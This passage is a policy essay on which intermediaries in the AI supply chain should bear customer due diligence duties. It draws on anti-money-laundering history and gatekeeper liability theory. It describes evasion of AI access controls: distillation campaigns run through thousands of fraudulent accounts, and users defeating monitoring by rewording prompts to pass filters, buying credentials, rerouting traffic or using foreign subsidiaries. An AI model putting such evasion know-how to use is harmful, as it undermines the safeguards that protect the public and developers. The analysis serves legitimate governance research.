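# Which intermediaries in the AI supply chain should carry due diligence duties

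## The AI supply chain and customer due diligence

Customer due diligence means identifying a customer, verifying their identity, judging the risk they pose and then monitoring their account. Banks do it because anti-money-laundering law requires it. Researchers and governments have proposed a similar duty for companies that sell access to powerful AI models or to the computers that run them. Deciding which companies should bear the duty is hard because a request to a model can pass through three or four firms, and a law could place the duty on any, all or none of them. Lawmakers faced the same choice over money laundering, and in the United States they bound banks but long exempted real-estate professionals.

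### The firms between a user and a model

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply chain as a network of organisations, where one firm is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. An automated search of more than 13,000 public documents found about 9,700 organisations. Many of these, such as chip makers, investors and data-labelling firms, never handle a user's request. Customer checks concern the smaller group of intermediaries through which access passes to the end user.

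A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a model and usually sells access to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A compute provider rents out computing power on which customers train or run models of their choice. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes services that offer ready-made models from its definition of compute providers, and that distinction is worth keeping. A compute provider knows whom it bills and how the customer uses the hardware, but it normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data. A managed model platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, runs another company's model and sells access to it under its own accounts, so it receives the requests on its own machines.

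Further down the chain, a model router such as OpenRouter offers many companies' models through one account and forwards each request to one of them. Other resellers buy access and sell it on. Some of these, the unauthorised relays, use accounts they have no right to share. A fine-tuning service changes how an existing model behaves by training it further on a customer's examples. The app builder puts a model inside a product, and the end user types into that product.

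Open-weight models do not come with such a chain, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Someone running one deals only with a compute provider if they rent chips, and with no intermediary if they own them.

Firms also hold several of these roles at once. Google trains models, rents out computing power and hosts other developers' models. A legal duty therefore has to apply to an activity, such as hosting a model for others, because a duty that applied to a type of company would miss much of what the largest companies do.

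### One request from end to end

Suppose a small company makes an app that helps people write computer scripts. The company uses its OpenRouter account to request Claude, Anthropic's family of models. OpenRouter sends the request to Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs Claude on Amazon's machines.

The user deals only with the app. She has accepted its terms and, if the app costs money, given it a card number. Her phone connects to the app's server, so the app builder sees her IP address and the words she typed. The builder largely decides how much more it learns about her. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further (*Safety best practices*). Many apps ask only for an email address.

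OpenRouter's customer is the app builder, who pays by buying credits. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* grant the builder a licence it may not transfer or sublicense. OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* (2025) listed contact details, credit purchases and IP addresses among the data it collects, and in this example they all describe the builder. The request comes from the app's server, so it does not carry the user's own IP address. The user's text passes through OpenRouter's systems, but OpenRouter does not store it by default. It keeps data about the request, such as its length and how long the answer took. OpenRouter also screens all traffic for child sexual abuse material and may keep what it flags. On certain routes that require retention for safety, OpenRouter or the firm hosting the model may keep any prompt and response to prevent abuse.

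The builder can attach a label to each of its users, but according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking* documentation, OpenRouter never sends the raw label upstream. Where a host requires a user identity, OpenRouter includes the label in a hash, a code that distinguishes users without revealing their names. If the builder attaches no label, all its users share one identity upstream, and a block triggered by one of them can affect the builder's whole account.

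At the next step, AWS's customer is OpenRouter, which it contracts with and bills, and whose servers send it the request. AWS also has the text, because the model runs on its hardware. Whether it keeps the text depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention* documentation, AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. To use Claude Fable 5 or its successors 5.1 and 5.2, a customer must agree that AWS may hold prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its staff review them, though some enterprise customers are exempt. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, if AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the account holder to ask about the use and may suspend a customer who does not reply. Here the email goes to OpenRouter, which may have no stored text to check.

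Anthropic, which made the model, sees almost nothing on this route. AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, as it explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, and it does not pass on prompts or answers. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, however, Bedrock customers could use it only if they consented to sharing their text with Anthropic, a condition that the security firm Securosis attacked in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*. AWS has since taken over reviewing that text, though Anthropic still requires that someone be able to review it. The two companies therefore decided by contract who may read a request, and they changed that decision within months.

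| Firm | Holds the contract with, and payment details of | Network address it sees | Text of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| App builder | The end user | The user's | Yes |
| Router | The app builder | The app server's | Passes through; not stored by default |
| Managed model platform | The router | The router's | Yes; storage depends on the model |
| Model developer | The platform | None | No |

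Each firm knows the one directly below it in the chain. The app builder is a nested customer of AWS, meaning a customer of AWS's customer that AWS serves without having identified. The woman with the phone is one level further down.

At least some of the records that would connect these links exist. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven routers, gateways and cloud platforms and found that at least six can log which caller used which model, and when, without keeping any text. OpenRouter does so by default. AWS by default records the caller and the requested model for ordinary Bedrock calls. But the caller in such a log is the account at that link, so an investigator would have to go from firm to firm and get each one to cooperate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026)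 that routers hold the data that would identify the user behind a request but have no obligation to share it.

A shorter chain helps only partly. If the app had called Anthropic directly, Anthropic would have seen the text, the account and the pattern of use over time, but the account would still have belonged to the app builder. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind a customer's users to Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported regions. They also require the customer, in this case the app builder, to help verify "Customer's identity and use of the Services".

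### What customer due diligence involves

The standard comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, lays out customer due diligence in its Recommendation 10, which Moody's, in *KYC in context*, describes as essentially the global reference point. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, has sketched how the practice might carry over to AI. Put together, the steps are these:

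1. Identify the customer. The firm asks for a name and address or, from a company, its registration details.
2. Verify the identity against something the customer cannot easily invent, such as an official document or a live photograph. Steps 1 and 2 make up the know-your-customer (KYC) check.
3. Find the beneficial owner, the person who in the end owns or controls the company or account, whoever's name is on it.
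4. Rate the risk. The firm asks what the customer wants the service for, decides what normal use would look like, and looks harder at customers who could do more damage.
5. Monitor the account against that expectation. A developer that rents far more computing power than its stated project needs would stand out.
6. Refuse service, suspend it, or report the activity to the authorities.

Step 3 matters when a ban depends on who owns the customer. Anthropic explained in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A subsidiary in Singapore would pass any check of its address and registration, so the seller can identify it only by checking who owns it.

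Writers on AI often use "KYC" for the whole sequence. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes usage logs and reports of suspicious activity in KYC. It matters which steps a proposal covers, because different firms can carry out different steps.

A firm that has a contract with the user but doesn't handle the traffic can do the first three, while a firm that handles the traffic without a contract can do little except monitor. Scale also affects how firms can check customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large, identifiable customers who train models on long-running jobs with the many small, often automated requests that arrive once a model is in use. Firms can feasibly check the training customers by hand, but they need software to check the requests.

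Three other practices are related to customer due diligence but serve different purposes. One is content filtering, which judges a piece of text regardless of who sent it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and supply complete reasoning. A filter would have no reason to block that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations of it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, looked to Anthropic like an attempt to copy the model. A filter's alerts can feed the monitoring in step 5, but filtering doesn't assess the customer.

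Model testing measures what a model can do, regardless of who its customers are. The European Union's AI Act requires such testing from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that these developers must identify, assess and mitigate systemic risks, though they typically cannot see harms that depend on the setting in which someone uses the model. A developer could fully meet this duty without knowing who its users are.

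Human-rights due diligence has a different purpose from customer due diligence. Under the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company looks for harm that its own operations and business relationships do to people, such as workers at a supplier. The company may examine a customer's conduct as part of this work, but the aim is not to verify every customer's identity.

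### Three aims, and the firms they point to

Much of the disagreement over who should screen comes from people having different dangers in mind.

One aim of customer due diligence is to prevent dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that the leading American companies use several layers of monitoring, with "mixed success", and must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Both the text of a request and the person behind it matter a great deal for this aim. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a security firm looking for weaknesses in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them. An unknown group in North Korea might type the same words. This is a reason to place duties on firms that can read the request and learn something about the user's purpose. The developer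 or the managed model platform is usually best placed to read the text, and the app builder to learn about the person. Due diligence for this aim also intrudes most on privacy, because it links a verified name to what may be an intimate conversation.

Governments and developers also want to enforce bans on particular countries or companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that a small group increasingly decides who may use the most advanced models and treats the decision as a matter of national security. The text of a customer's requests is nearly irrelevant to enforcing a ban, because a barred company is still barred when it asks for help with a spreadsheet. Enforcement depends instead on the customer's identity, ownership, location and payment details. The firm that signs up the customer is best placed to collect these, even if it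 is a router or a small reseller. A blunt government ban can also shut out other users. The United States briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them by the end of June 2026. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese firms from copying the models, but only because they in effect stopped everyone from using them.

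The remaining aim is to prevent unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and much of it is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools for the purpose. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes unauthorised distillation by the intent to extract a model's capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. A single prompt does not reveal that intent, so it has to be inferred from volume and repetition across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, though it says that industry partners corroborated some of its account. It is less certain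 how much such copying helps, and IAPS notes that training on another model's outputs does not always improve the model being trained.

An app builder with a few hundred users would not notice such a campaign. The model developer might notice one on its own API, but CNAS points out that if a campaign were spread across OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and AWS, each company would see only a fragment. This aim is therefore a reason to place duties on the firms with the most traffic and to give them a way to share information.

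A duty designed for one of these aims can easily fall on a firm that cannot help with another. If every firm had the duty, the same passport would be checked three or four times along a single route, with no guarantee that anyone had checked the person at the end of it. When several firms could do the check, which of them should be required to?

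## How exempting real-estate professionals weakened anti-money-laundering law

A house sale passes through several firms, much as a request to an AI model does. For most of this century, US law required banks and most mortgage lenders to run anti-money-laundering programmes but exempted those who handle the sale, such as title companies, escrow agents and lawyers. Someone who needed no mortgage could therefore buy a house through a company, and nobody handling the sale had to find out who owned that company.

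### From the Bank Secrecy Act to a "temporary" exemption

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to make banks keep records useful to criminal, tax and regulatory investigators. In 1992 it also let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions, according to *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), a ruling of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. The Act's definition of a financial institution extends well beyond banks and includes "persons involved in real estate closings and settlements". At a closing, the buyer pays and receives title to the property.

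The Patriot Act of 2001 required every institution within that definition to set up an anti-money-laundering programme, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. The requirement took effect on 24 April 2002. Five days later the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) temporarily exempted several industries, including real-estate closings, and did so again that November. FinCEN wanted time to study how the requirement should apply to each industry.

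FinCEN began its study by asking which participants in a transaction should have anti-money-laundering duties, and AI regulators now face the same question about the AI supply chain. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Program Requirements for "Persons Involved in Real Estate Closings and Settlements"* (2003) listed the people who might take part in even a simple house sale: brokers, lawyers for each side, a lender, a title insurer, an escrow agent, an appraiser and various inspectors. FinCEN proposed to cover those whose services a launderer could abuse and those who could tell what the transaction was for. It also gave weight to whether a participant handled the money and whether the sale could go ahead without them. By these tests, a professional who structured the deal would matter far more than a property inspector.

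By 2003 the American Land Title Association, an industry group, had already listed warning signs of money laundering, including buyers who used a nominee for no apparent reason or seemed to know little about the property.

FinCEN nonetheless issued no permanent nationwide rule for residential sales until 2024. The exemption from the programme requirement remained in the federal regulations even after that rule was issued. In June 2026, eCFR's *Exempted anti-money laundering programs for certain financial institutions* still listed it under the heading "temporary exemption", alongside exemptions for pawnbrokers, travel agencies and sellers of cars and boats.

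### How a cash purchase avoided the check

*Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) gives a simple example. Someone with $1 million to hide could deposit it in an American bank, but the bank would have to find out who they were. Instead, they can form a shell company, which has no real business, and use it to buy a $1 million house "all cash", meaning without a loan. The exemption never lifted the separate duty to report payments above $10,000 in physical cash.

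The shell company sends its money to the firm handling the closing, which passes it to the seller. The seller's bank has checked the seller, who is its customer, but has no such relationship with the buyer. The closing firm deals with both sides, but under the exemption it doesn't have to ask who owns the shell company, and the public record names only the company. If the owner later sells the house to an honest buyer, the proceeds look like those of any other sale.

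With a mortgage, the lender would normally have had its own anti-money-laundering programme and a reason to examine the borrower. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulations for Residential Real Estate Transfers* (2024) is based largely on this difference between financed and non-financed purchases.

The gap is narrower than the example suggests, because the exemption left buyers wholly unchecked less often than it left the authorities without a link between bank records and title records. The title company that challenged the 2024 rule submitted evidence that cash buyers "almost always" pay from an account at a bank or credit union with an anti-money-laundering programme, and the Texas court noted that FinCEN did not dispute it. The buyer's bank may well have identified the person who controls the money, then. But when that money goes to a closing firm in a large transfer, the bank has no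 duty to record which house was bought or who now owns it. FinCEN explained that investigators who want to know how many houses a suspect has bought this way may have to issue subpoenas and travel from county to county, because local offices keep the title records.

### The targeting orders and the 2024 rule

In 2016 FinCEN started to fill the gap with geographic targeting orders, which last up to 180 days unless renewed. The orders required certain title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought homes above a set price, without a loan, in selected metropolitan areas. FinCEN repeatedly extended them to new areas and forms of payment.

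FinCEN found that about 42% of the purchases reported between 2017 and early 2024 involved a person or company that was also the subject of a suspicious activity report, the form a bank files to alert the authorities. It also drew on a finding by Global Financial Integrity, a non-profit that studies illicit finance, that nearly 61% of federal money-laundering cases involving real estate between 2016 and 2021 included at least one transfer in a county the orders did not cover.

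Neither figure shows how much laundering the exemption allowed. A suspicious activity report records only a bank's suspicion, and the 42% is hard to interpret without the rate among similar buyers who took out mortgages. The 61% shows that laundering happened outside the selected areas, but it doesn't show that the orders pushed launderers from one county to another. Those areas covered only part of the country, so some laundering would have happened elsewhere even without the orders.

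The 2024 rule replaced this patchwork with a single national reporting duty and no minimum price. It covered non-financed transfers of homes to companies and trusts, with exceptions for events such as death and divorce. A purchase funded by a private lender with no anti-money-laundering duties still counted as non-financed. Sales to named individuals stayed outside the rule, even when the buyer paid cash. Closing firms had to file a report identifying the buyer and its beneficial owners and describing the payment. FinCEN did not ask them to run the full programme envisaged in the Patriot Act, so they did not have to rate the buyer's risk or monitor what happened after the sale.

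FinCEN used a ranked list of seven functions, which it called a cascade, to decide which firm should report a sale. The duty attached to the function, so a firm could not avoid it by calling itself something else. The duty fell first on the closing agent named on the settlement statement. If there was none, it moved to whoever prepared that statement, then to whoever filed the deed, then to the title insurer, and so on down to the person who drew up the deed. Only one firm had to file for each sale, and the firms could agree in writing that another of them would do it. They could also reasonably rely on information from one another.

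FinCEN also considered giving the duty to people outside the closing. It rejected county clerks because they rarely deal with both buyer and seller, and buyers because buyers and sellers would be less willing to share personal details with each other than with a professional. Lawyers' associations asked for an exemption, citing client confidentiality. FinCEN refused, reasoning that a client's identity and fees are not generally privileged and that it would be odd to regulate a closing only when a non-lawyer conducted it.

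FinCEN expected the rule to produce 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and to cost $428 million to $690 million in the first year, or roughly $680 per report at the midpoints. A compliance firm later said the burden was far lower than the government had projected, according to MLex's *US real estate rule far less burdensome than anticipated, compliance firm says*, although compliance firms have an interest in keeping the rule.

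### Why a court struck the rule down

FinCEN had planned to require reporting from 1 December 2025 but postponed it to 1 March 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide* (2026). On 19 March, Judge Jeremy Kernodle vacated the rule nationwide in the *Flowers* case. Firms had at least 30 days after a closing to file, so the rule was vacated before any report was due.

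The case depended on the meaning of "suspicious", because FinCEN had relied mainly on its power to require reports of "any suspicious transaction". Judge Kernodle read this as covering transactions that tend to arouse a belief that something is wrong, and held that FinCEN had not shown that every non-financed purchase by a company or trust does so. Some criminals buy houses this way, but if that were enough, nearly every kind of transaction would be suspicious. Buyers also have ordinary reasons to do it, since paying cash saves interest and owning property through a company limits legal risk.

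He gave the 42% figure little weight. It came from areas and price ranges that FinCEN had chosen to monitor, and banks may file too many suspicious activity reports out of caution.

FinCEN's other argument relied on a power to make businesses maintain "appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". Kernodle took this to mean procedures for reports that another provision already required. He reasoned that FinCEN's reading would let the agency demand any report it liked, so the limit to suspicious transactions would have no effect.

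A month earlier, a federal court in Florida had considered the same provisions and upheld the rule in *Fidelity National Financial v. Bessent*. Judge Wendy Berger held that suspicion need not concern a particular transaction and that FinCEN could rely on its experience with the targeting orders. A second Texas court, in *Corley v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, rejected a different challenge and held that Congress's power over interstate commerce covered the rule. *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*, by the law firm Katten, compares the three decisions.

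Both conflicting rulings went to appeal. Fidelity appealed the Florida ruling on 17 April, according to ALTA's *Fidelity Appeals FinCEN Ruling as Legal Fight Over Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Fidelity National Financial Inc. v. Bessent* (2026) summarises a brief that business groups filed in August, which supported Fidelity and also attacked FinCEN's cost-benefit analysis. FinCEN appealed the Texas ruling on 11 May. It argues that Kernodle misapplied his own reading of the statute, according to MLex's 17 August report, *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026). A title-industry lawyer quoted in LTAMS's *The FinCEN Rule in Limbo* expected the Texas appeal to take eight to twelve months, which would put a decision in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, firms need not file reports. If the rule returns, FinCEN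 will not make them report sales they handled while the order was in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*.

The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to create another possible source of the same information, a national register of companies' beneficial owners, but the Treasury severely curtailed it. Nearly two dozen states sued over that decision in October 2026, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*.

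In *Flowers*, Kernodle decided only that the existing statute did not authorise this rule. He did not reach the constitutional arguments, so the ruling leaves open whether Congress could impose such a duty. The case is a warning about legal drafting, because a regulator's power to demand reports of suspicious activity may not extend to reports on everyone who uses a risky route.

### Countries that covered estate agents

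Other countries have applied anti-money-laundering rules to estate agents for much longer than the United States. The European Union extended its rules to them in a 2001 directive. Britain has applied such rules since 2004, but for years the duty focused on the agent's client, who is usually the seller. Only the 2017 regulations made clear that agents must also check the buyer, who is the party that brings any dirty money into a sale.

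British estate agents filed only 179 suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2014, out of about 354,000 from all sectors, according to the National Crime Agency's annual report. Britain has roughly a million property sales a year, so that is one report for every several thousand sales. Agents' share of all reports would be small in any case, because banks see far more transactions.

In the Channel 4 documentary *From Russia with Cash* (2015), undercover reporters, one posing as a Russian official, viewed expensive London homes and told the estate agents that the money was stolen from the state. The agents were still willing to go ahead. The programme-makers chose whom to test, so the film doesn't show how common this was, but those agents did not lack information. Penalties were also modest. In 2019 HMRC, the tax authority that supervises estate agents, fined Countrywide, then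 one of the UK's largest chains, £215,000 for breaching anti-money-laundering regulations.

Australia's main anti-money-laundering law dates from 2006, but governments put off extending it to estate agents, lawyers and accountants until Parliament passed the change in November 2024. The new duties began on 1 July 2026, so it is too early to tell how well agents comply.

### What the studies found

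The US targeting orders applied in some places and not in others, so researchers could test whether identifying buyers changes what they do. Two studies did this and found very different results.

Hundtofte and Rantala treated the orders as an outside shock to demand for luxury homes from shell companies paying cash, and found that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70% once buyers could no longer count on anonymity. In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (2022), Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi compared counties under the orders with counties outside them and found no discernible effect on purchases by companies. They suggested that weak checking and enforcement might explain this.

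The 70% figure is hard to accept as a measure of deterred laundering, because it would mean that most companies buying homes with cash did so for anonymity, and there are many ordinary reasons to use a company. The first orders also left out purchases paid for by wire transfer, so a buyer could avoid a report by changing the form of payment. Even if the null result is right and launderers kept buying, the reports could still have helped to catch them. FinCEN, which ran the programme, says police used the data to open new investigations and support seizures, but it gives no count of convictions.

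It is easier to test whether firms carry out a check. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They posed as consultants seeking an anonymous company and randomly varied how risky the customer looked and what the email said about the rules. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all.

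Firms in tax havens followed the international standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling a firm about the standard didn't make it more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra to avoid the checks made it less likely to ask for certified documents. The experiment recorded only email replies, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. But it compared thousands of firms on the same request, which makes it much stronger evidence about compliance than a count of reports. It suggests that a duty has little effect where nobody tests whether firms perform it.

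There is good evidence that when checks cover one route for money but not another, money shifts to the unchecked route. From 2017 many countries began to exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts and other financial assets to catch tax evasion, but the scheme left out real estate. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry, in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022), used British records of property purchases by foreign companies and found that these purchases rose in response. They estimated that about a quarter of the money that left tax havens because of the scheme went into property. The scheme involved tax reporting rather than anti-money-laundering screening, but critics of the US exemption describe the same mechanism.

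*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams, found that when Colombia tightened its anti-money-laundering rules for banks in 2008, deposits fell in the municipalities with the most drug trafficking. The banks that lost these deposits then lent less elsewhere, which hurt ordinary businesses. The study doesn't show that the criminal money that left the banks also left the drug trade.

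Estimates suggest that the anti-money-laundering system as a whole stops very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities in the EU finally confiscated 1.1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, calculated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

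These percentages are uncertain because nobody can observe total criminal income, so each estimate divides a known sum by a guess. More importantly, seizures don't measure deterrence. The figures leave out fraudsters who give up because moving the money has become too difficult, and those who pay launderers a larger cut. Still, the estimates rule out the possibility that the system catches most of the criminal money passing through it.

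Screening also harms customers who have done nothing wrong. A bank earns little from a small, risky account and can face a large penalty if it misjudges the customer, so it may close the account or refuse to open it, a practice called de-risking. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported on a survey of banks along the Mexican border and estimated that 80% had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. About the same share limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk. Some of the closures were presumably justified, but the survey doesn't show which ones. Banks have also cut off whole foreign banks in the same way. A cloud platform faces a similar problem when it serves a reseller.

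### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The clearest lesson for AI is that if a developer must screen its customers but a reseller of the same model need not, a barred user has an obvious reason to go to the reseller. A barred company can also hide behind a foreign subsidiary when buying from an AI seller, just as a house buyer can hide behind a shell company.

The British figures and *Global Shell Games* also show that extending a duty to more firms may achieve little by itself. A small reseller earns money from each customer it accepts and may never see the harm a customer causes. If a law placed a duty on such firms, someone would need to send them test customers and punish the firms that let them through. De-risking is just as likely in AI, where a company facing heavy penalties might refuse students, small security firms or whole countries.

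The US real-estate exemption was supposed to allow time for study and is now 24 years old. A legislature that wants to exempt small app builders or routers at first can write an end date into the law. *Flowers* suggests that the law should also say plainly whether the regulator may demand information about every customer on a given route or only about suspicious ones.

But money differs from model outputs in ways that weaken the comparison. When someone spends $1 million on a house, the money moves from one account to another, and both banks record it. A court can seize the house years later, so a report filed a month after the sale can still help recover the money. FinCEN cites, for example, a settlement to recover more than $700 million in assets allegedly traceable to corruption at a Malaysian sovereign wealth fund.

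Anyone who has a model's answer can copy it without limit, and the seller can't take it back. If a company has collected millions of answers to train its own model, closing its accounts stops it from collecting more, but it keeps the answers it has. Someone who has obtained working instructions for a cyberattack also keeps them after losing access. Checks before access, and monitoring quick enough to interrupt a campaign, therefore matter more in AI than a report filed afterwards. Seizure rates, the usual measure of success against laundering, have no real equivalent in AI.

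In some respects AI companies are better placed than banks to carry out due diligence. A closing agent sees a payment and has to infer the crime behind it, while the firm that runs a model can often read the user's request. There are also far fewer developers of the most advanced models than there are estate agents, so checks by those developers could reach a large share of users, though often only through resellers.

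Money launderers also have different incentives from people who misuse AI. Launderers want money they can spend openly, so they eventually have to return to banks, property or other legitimate businesses, and each return gives someone another chance to catch them. Someone who has got what they wanted from a model may never need to come back, and someone who can make do with an open-weight model on their own hardware never has to approach a firm that screens its customers.

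## How to decide which intermediary should screen

Courts and legislatures faced similar choices long before AI, such as whether accountants should be liable for their clients' frauds and whether websites should be liable for what users post. Legal scholars developed a theory from these disputes, and lawmakers can apply its tests to each firm between a user and a model.

### Gatekeepers and the cheapest cost avoider

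In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable if they neither committed the misconduct nor benefited most from it, but might have prevented it. A gatekeeper in this sense is a private party that can disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant who refuses to approve a company's accounts may stop it from selling shares on false figures.

Kraakman set four conditions for making someone a gatekeeper, which Zittrain (2006) later applied to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter it. Private incentives to prevent it must be missing or inadequate. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather deal with someone else. Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper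 to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper.

The condition about penalties is easiest to meet when the wrongdoer is abroad, because an American court has little power to punish, for example, a hacking group in North Korea. The case for screening domestic users depends more on how hard they are to identify, since the court can do much more to punish someone like a fraudster in Ohio.

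The economic theory of accidents offers a way to choose among several intermediaries. In 1970 Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. He and Jon Hirschoff later called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". Rosenzweig (2024), in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, gives the example of a ladder manufacturer, which can probably prevent falls more cheaply than all the individual buyers can.

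By this reasoning, liability should fall first on the wrongdoer, who can most easily prevent the harm by not committing the crime. *Foundations For Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) explains why that often fails online. Wrongdoers may be impossible to identify, live outside the courts' jurisdiction, or lack the money to pay for the harm. Spier and Van Loo find the case for making a platform liable strongest when the victims are bystanders. Bystanders cannot protect themselves by leaving the platform, so the platform loses no business when they get hurt. Most victims of a cyberattack planned with an AI model would be bystanders. But when a company copies a model without permission, the most direct victim is the model's developer, which already has a commercial reason to stop the copying.

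Kraakman's conditions and Calabresi's ranking can give different answers. A supply chain always has a cheapest avoider, even if that firm would be bad at the job, but it may have no firm that meets Kraakman's conditions. Tuch (2017) argues in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeeper liability is very hard to justify to wary policymakers, because its advocates must show that adding it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than relying on penalties for the individuals and companies responsible. But Tuch was writing about corporate fraud, where the state can usually sue the company. Direct penalties are much weaker against an anonymous user abroad.

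### Five tests

Rosenzweig broke the search for the cheapest avoider into six questions and applied them to the firms that carry social media content. They cover, among other things, who knows most about the risk, who can act on it most precisely and whose intervention would do the least damage to everyone else. He answered them qualitatively because the data needed to calculate the answers do not exist. For AI, too, nobody has measured most of the relevant quantities. Combined with Kraakman's conditions, the questions reduce to five:

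1. What can the firm see of the customer and the use?
2. Can it stop the use?
3. Does it gain or lose by stopping it?
4. How easily can customers go round it?
5. What does the check cost the firm and its honest customers?

This list omits Kraakman's condition about penalties. That condition helps to decide whether any firm should screen, but it can't help to choose between firms because the answer is the same for every firm in the chain.

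Airlines do well on most of these tests. Heim and colleagues cite them as a precedent for using private firms to enforce public rules, since regulations require airlines to verify passengers' identities and sometimes to deny boarding. An airline meets the passenger in person, can keep them off the aircraft and loses one fare if it does. The passenger gains little by going to a rival with the same duty, and the check takes a few minutes. It is hard to find a firm in the AI supply chain that does as well on all five tests.

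### What a firm can see

CNAS sorts the evidence about a request into four kinds of signal, including prompt, identity and network signals. Prompt signals come from the text of the user's request and the model's answer. Identity signals show who is asking, and include the account's email address, age and payment method, and the API key (a secret code that a program uses to log in). Network signals show where the request comes from. Examples are an IP address in a different country from the account's billing address, and traffic from a home connection when the customer is supposed to be a company.

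Behavioural signals appear only over time. They include how many requests an account sends, whether many accounts use the same template and how fast they switch to a newly released model. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign that it attributed to MiniMax, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly, so this signal is stronger evidence when combined with others.

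CNAS devised the categories to detect distillation, but they are also useful for the other aims of due diligence. Identity signals matter most for enforcing bans, and preventing misuse requires both prompt and identity signals.

Users can defeat each kind of signal separately. They can word prompts to get past an automated filter, buy someone else's credentials, route traffic through another country or mix their requests with other people's. But the model has to receive the prompt to answer it, so the firm that runs the model can in principle read the prompt even when the identity, network and behavioural signals it receives all describe a reseller rather than the user.

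A lawmaker also has to decide whether to judge a firm by what it sees now or by what it could see. Judging a firm by what it sees now can penalize it for screening, as two early internet cases show. In 1991 a New York court found CompuServe, an online service, not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it considered the company a passive distributor. Four years later another New York court held a rival service, Prodigy, to the stricter standard of a publisher for what its users posted, because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards for objectionable material.

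Spier and Van Loo argue that courts should ask whether a firm has the technical and financial capability to prevent harm, since a rule based on past practice rewards firms that don't look for it. Similarly, an AI law that applied only to firms that store prompts would give routers and cloud platforms a reason not to store them. The drawback of a rule based on capability is that almost any firm that handles traffic could read more of it, and customers often have good reasons to want firms to read less.

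### Whether the firm can stop the use, and whether it wants to

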